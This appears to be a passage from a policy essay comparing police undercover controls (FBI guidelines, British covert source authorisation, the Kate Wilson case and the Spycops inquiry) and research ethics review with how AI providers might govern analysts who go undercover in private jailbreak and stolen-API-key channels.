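The committee can recommend approval only by consensus. If one of the department's lawyers objects and the head of the Criminal Division agrees, only the Attorney General or Deputy Attorney General can approve the operation. An earlier version, the US Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guidelines on FBI Undercover Operations* (1992), also requires a prosecutor's letter supporting any sensitive operation. An office that wants more time must describe its results or explain why it has none.

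This lets lawyers outside the FBI stop an operation. But they work for the same department as the FBI, no judge takes part, and a suspect cannot enforce the guidelines in court. The guidelines also don't cover informants unless an undercover employee is involved, so separate rules would apply to a hobbyist the FBI had recruited inside a jailbreak group.

Outsiders can judge only part of the system. *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance*, a 2005 review by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, reported that undercover operations had rarely led to civil lawsuits. That is weak evidence of good conduct, since people who never learn that an agent deceived them cannot sue. The FBI also keeps some of its rules secret. It refused to give The Washington Times (2022) its current investigations manual and pointed the newspaper to a 2016 version. The Intercept's *Undercover FBI Agents Swarm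 the Internet Seeking Contact* (2017) relied on a leaked counterterrorism manual that gave agents broad authority to work undercover online.

### A British authorisation, step by step

A British police force that wants to put an undercover officer into a closed Telegram group that sells stolen API keys must authorise the officer as a covert human intelligence source. It must also take account of the Home Office code of practice, even where the force's internal advice contradicts the code.

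An assistant chief constable, or an officer of similar rank, normally decides whether to approve the deployment. It must be necessary for a purpose listed in the law, which here is preventing or detecting crime, since stealing API keys is a crime. It must also be proportionate. The application should compare the seriousness of the thefts with the intrusion, and explain which other methods the force considered and why they would not work. If the company whose keys are on sale could identify the thief from its own records, the force should probably try that first.

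The applicant must also address "collateral intrusion", meaning intrusion on people who are not the targets. Some members of the group may only be curious, and others may talk about their health or marriages. The force should plan how to avoid collecting such details and how to handle any it does collect.

The authorisation lasts up to twelve months, with reviews during that time. One officer looks after the undercover officer day to day, another supervises the arrangement, and the force keeps records of the tasks it sets and the information it receives. Since 2014, a deployment of more than a year has needed a chief constable's approval and the prior agreement of an outside commissioner, who is now a judicial commissioner (a serving or former senior judge). The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office inspects forces' records, and anyone who believes the police have spied on them unlawfully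 can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

### Kate Wilson and the open-ended authorisation

Most of these steps already existed in July 2003, when Metropolitan Police officer Mark Kennedy began an undercover deployment as Mark Stone. His managers sent him to the Sumac Centre, a meeting place for campaign groups in Nottingham. Within four months he had started a sexual relationship with Kate Wilson, an activist who did not know he was a policeman. They shared a house and he went to her family's events. They separated in February 2005, but he stayed close to her and the police kept collecting information about her.

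Kennedy's managers had authorisations throughout. In Wilson's case against the police, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2021) examined the paperwork and found that it "could hardly have been more open-ended". The first authorisation let Kennedy form relationships with unnamed people who gathered at the centre, but it set no explicit limits on how or where. In December 2003 an acting assistant chief constable approved a plan for him to move in with activists, which would give him more "extremist contacts". Successive reviews recorded that the operation still met the criteria.

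Under a 2005 renewal, Kennedy was to report only on people who showed a propensity for crime or disorder, but the renewal included no explanation of how anyone would enforce this. His managers first listed Wilson as a subject in June 2005, about four months after the relationship ended.

The tribunal pointed out that the Sumac Centre was not a criminal organisation. Some of the groups that met there had never considered breaking the law. The tribunal said that placing an officer among them in the hope that he would eventually meet suspects was "akin to a fishing expedition".

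The police admitted breaching three articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that they had breached two more. The tribunal's *Press Summary* (2021) also lists failures of supervision. The same officer supervised Kennedy throughout, and senior officers knew about the relationship, chose not to know, or negligently missed clear signs of it. The tribunal's *Remedy Order* (2022) records that the police agreed to pay Wilson about £226,000.

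The tribunal did not find that the law on authorisations breached the Convention. The police had the right forms and senior enough people to sign them, but nobody used the forms to limit what Kennedy did.

### What the Undercover Policing Inquiry has found so far

The British government set up the Undercover Policing Inquiry in 2015, after revelations about officers like Kennedy. More than ten years later, the inquiry has published findings only on the years 1968 to 1982. Its *Tranche 1 Interim Report* (2023) examines the Special Demonstration Squad, a Metropolitan Police unit that infiltrated political groups.

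The squad's stated purpose was to help police control demonstrations. The inquiry recovered about 2,600 of its reports from just over three years in the 1970s. About 1,400 concerned the identity and lives of individuals, and only 200 covered plans for events that might have affected public order. The surviving files somewhat understate how much officers wrote about public order, but the inquiry's chairman, Sir John Mitting, still concluded that the squad's stated purpose could not explain most of the reporting.

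Managers let the recipients decide whether the personal details were useful. Police usually opened a file on anyone whose name appeared in more than a few reports, and some of those files apparently still exist.

Mitting accepted that the squad had helped police prepare for demonstrations, though sometimes by confirming the obvious. He considered only three of the groups it infiltrated in those years legitimate targets: (Provisional) Sinn Fein and two that he named only in a secret report. He concluded that the end had not justified the means, and that the squad would soon have closed if the public had known how it worked. Six of its officers had sexual relationships with at least 13 women during this period, according to the Centre for Women's Justice's *Undercover Police Inquiry first interim report* (2023).

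The squad had outside approval, because the Home Office had to authorise and fund it every year. In 1976 a police working party reviewed the squad and found every justification for continuing it. But the working party's terms of reference left out the hardest questions, including whether officers should enter people's homes by deception, take posts such as branch treasurer, or use the identities of dead children. The inquiry found no sign that senior police or Home Office officials had considered these questions either.

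The Spycops inquiry has not yet ruled on evidence about later years. The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry* describes an internal police report, probably from 2014 or 2015, that listed 24 allegations of sexual relationships against 19 officers. The inquiry has since identified seven more officers. One man told police investigators in 2013 and the inquiry in 2022 that he had had no such relationship, then admitted one in July 2026 after a member of the public came forward. Supervisors who rely on an undercover officer's own account can easily miss this kind of misconduct.

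The inquiry finished hearing open evidence about the squad in September 2026, and the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen expects another interim report in 2027, according to its guide, *Undercover Policing Inquiry*. The inquiry has not examined the separate unit that deployed Kennedy, or current practice, and may never do so. In July 2026 the Home Office opened a consultation on the remaining work, *Future of the Undercover Policing Inquiry* (2026). Mitting is about to retire, and the Home Office called this "an opportune moment to reflect", as quoted in Camden New Journal's *Campaigners fear 'spy cops' inquiry may be shut down*. The inquiry has cost £145 million. Campaigners suspect a cover-up and blame police secrecy for the delays. In their press release, *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry* (merrick202, 2026), they complain that the official questionnaire had no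 option for completing the inquiry as planned.

The squad and Kennedy's operation failed for similar reasons. Their aims were so vague that no result could have shown the work was finished, since there is always more intelligence to gather about "subversion" or disorder. Managers could renew the work without saying what would end it, so the squad lasted about 40 years and Kennedy's deployment six. Officers also reported on almost everyone they met, because nobody had effectively decided whom to leave out.

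Inspection cannot fix this if inspectors get incomplete or false information. The inquiry heard that police had destroyed relevant files before it began, according to Morning Star's *Police admit destroying files in Spycops inquiry*. Lawless (2026) reports in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* that MI5, the domestic security service, repeatedly gave a false account of its dealings with a neo-Nazi informer.

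### Ethics boards and the question of consent

Some university researchers watch criminal forums without telling the members. An ethics board, which American universities call an institutional review board, decides whether they may do this. Researchers normally need people's informed consent, but American federal rules let a board waive it if the study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and will not harm the participants' rights or welfare.

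Boards commonly waive consent for studies of criminal forums. A forum may have tens of thousands of pseudonymous accounts, many of them abandoned, so researchers could not reach everyone. Announcing the study would change what people wrote and might expose the researchers to retaliation. A signed consent form could even put a member at greater risk, because it might be the only document linking a real name to an admission of crime. In return, researchers usually agree to study the group as a whole, remove usernames and avoid quotations that a search engine could trace.

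These arguments are strongest for forums that anyone can read. In a private channel, members have more reason to expect privacy, and a researcher who invents a persona to get in is deceiving them as well as observing them. The risk may not be minimal either, since a leaked archive could get a member fired or prosecuted.

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts the older ethics of medical and behavioral research to computer science. Under its principles, researchers should respect people, weigh benefits against harms, distribute both fairly, and respect the law and the public interest. They should also consider everyone a study might affect, including people who are not its subjects. For a team watching thieves trade API keys, that would include the keys' owners, who are losing money during the study. The report is guidance and has no legal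 force.

Some deceptive studies escape proper review because a board decides that they do not involve human subjects. University of Minnesota researchers secretly sent flawed code to the volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system to see whether they would notice. The university's board had concluded that this was not research on humans. The volunteers disagreed, and in 2021 they stopped accepting contributions from the university. Even a board that sees the problem may lack the power to act. The Zurich committee, for example, could not stop the Reddit experiment.

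### What companies have published

AI providers publish a lot about the misuse they catch but very little about how they control their own covert work. No major provider appears to have published a policy on when its staff, or a firm it hires, may enter a closed group under a false identity, and there seems to be no public audit of such work. Companies may well have internal rules, but outsiders cannot tell what the rules allow or whether anyone follows them. Providers can reasonably keep personas secret and still publish their rules, as the Home Office and the US Department of Justice have done.

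The law fills only part of this gap. The EU's data protection regulation requires a company to assess the risks in writing before it starts monitoring that is likely to endanger people's rights. This is the closest equivalent to a police authorisation, but the company writes the assessment itself and consults the regulator only if it cannot reduce a high risk. Many American states license private investigators, though they often exempt employees who investigate only for their own employer. The US Department of Justice advises adopting written rules of engagement, but its advice is not binding. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists public forums and social media as places a provider might look for signs of misuse, but sets no rules for entering private ones.

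Hiring a security firm can make responsibility even less clear. A provider may receive a report based on conversations in a closed channel without knowing what the firm's analyst said to get in. A provider's policy should therefore cover anyone it pays for covert work, and its contracts should let it inspect their records.

### A request to join a private jailbreak channel

Suppose an AI provider's security team wants to send an analyst into a private Discord channel with 400 members. From what the team has seen, most are hobbyists who compare jailbreaks, but about eight seem to be selling stolen API keys. The team's request is to "join the channel and monitor jailbreak activity." The controls on police undercover work offer a way to test that request.

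A British police force would have trouble showing that covert work against jailbreak writers was necessary, because writing a jailbreak is not usually a crime. That test is too strict for a company that wants to repair its model. A company could instead approve covert work only when there is a specific risk of serious harm or theft and a question that the analyst can answer. An analyst could then be approved to find out who is selling customers' keys, but not to "monitor jailbreak activity", which has no end point.

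Proportionality requires the team to consider less intrusive methods. It could search the provider's logs for jailbreaks that are already public, or pay people to report new ones. It could also approach the channel's moderators openly, since many hobbyists would explain a jailbreak in return for credit. These methods would not cover the key sellers, but the analyst can contact them without joining the channel if they deal with strangers, as the seller who talked to Okta did. If they sell only to members, there is a reasonable case for joining it undercover.

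The other 392 members are bystanders. The analyst should save posts about stolen keys, record useful jailbreaks without usernames, and not start private conversations with hobbyists. The provider should promise not to match the hobbyists' usernames with its customer accounts, because a match could reveal their names and months of their prompts. The analyst would need an exception for credible plans to hurt someone.

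The approval could last 30 days and end automatically unless the analyst has found evidence about the keys. It should cover one channel, so the analyst could not follow members into other groups as Kennedy did. Someone outside the security team should sign it, and a colleague other than the analyst's usual supervisor should read the persona's messages.

Outside inspection is the hardest control for a provider to copy. No commissioner inspects companies' undercover work, and an auditor chosen and paid by the provider would have an incentive to be lenient. The hobbyists could not easily complain, because they would probably never learn that they had been monitored. Wilson could bring her case only because Kennedy's identity had become public. A provider could at least publish how many closed groups it entered each year, how many people it recorded, and how many of them were found to be doing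 what it suspected.

With these limits, the provider could reasonably approve the request. Its approval would not give the analyst the protection from prosecution that a British police authorisation can. If detectives had asked the provider to join the channel, police rules would also apply.

### Speed and the power to punish

Companies can object that such a process would slow urgent work. A jailbreak can spread within hours, and an analyst who waits for a committee may act too late to prevent harm. Government experience gives this objection some support. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General audited the FBI's national security work and found that approval for certain sensitive undercover operations took too long.

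Police rules allow for emergencies. In Britain, a senior officer can approve an urgent deployment orally for 72 hours. Under the 1992 FBI guidelines, an assistant director can allow a sensitive operation to begin for up to 30 days, and the committee must ratify the decision at its next meeting. A provider could let an on-call lawyer approve three days' access by telephone. The most urgent tasks, reading a public post and testing the jailbreak in it, need no false identity and should need no special approval. Getting into a closed group often takes days or weeks, so an hour spent on a written request would rarely make much difference.

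Companies can also argue that police controls exist because the state can search homes and imprison people, while companies cannot. This is a good reason for lighter rules, and a provider should not need a judge's permission to spend a month in a Discord channel. But Wilson's case was about what Kennedy did to her private life, and her complaint would have been much the same if he had worked for a private firm.

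A company also has some power to punish. It can close an account that someone needs for work, and pass a username to other firms or to the police. If police prosecute someone, a court can examine how the police got their evidence, but a hobbyist who loses an account may never learn that an undercover analyst was the reason.
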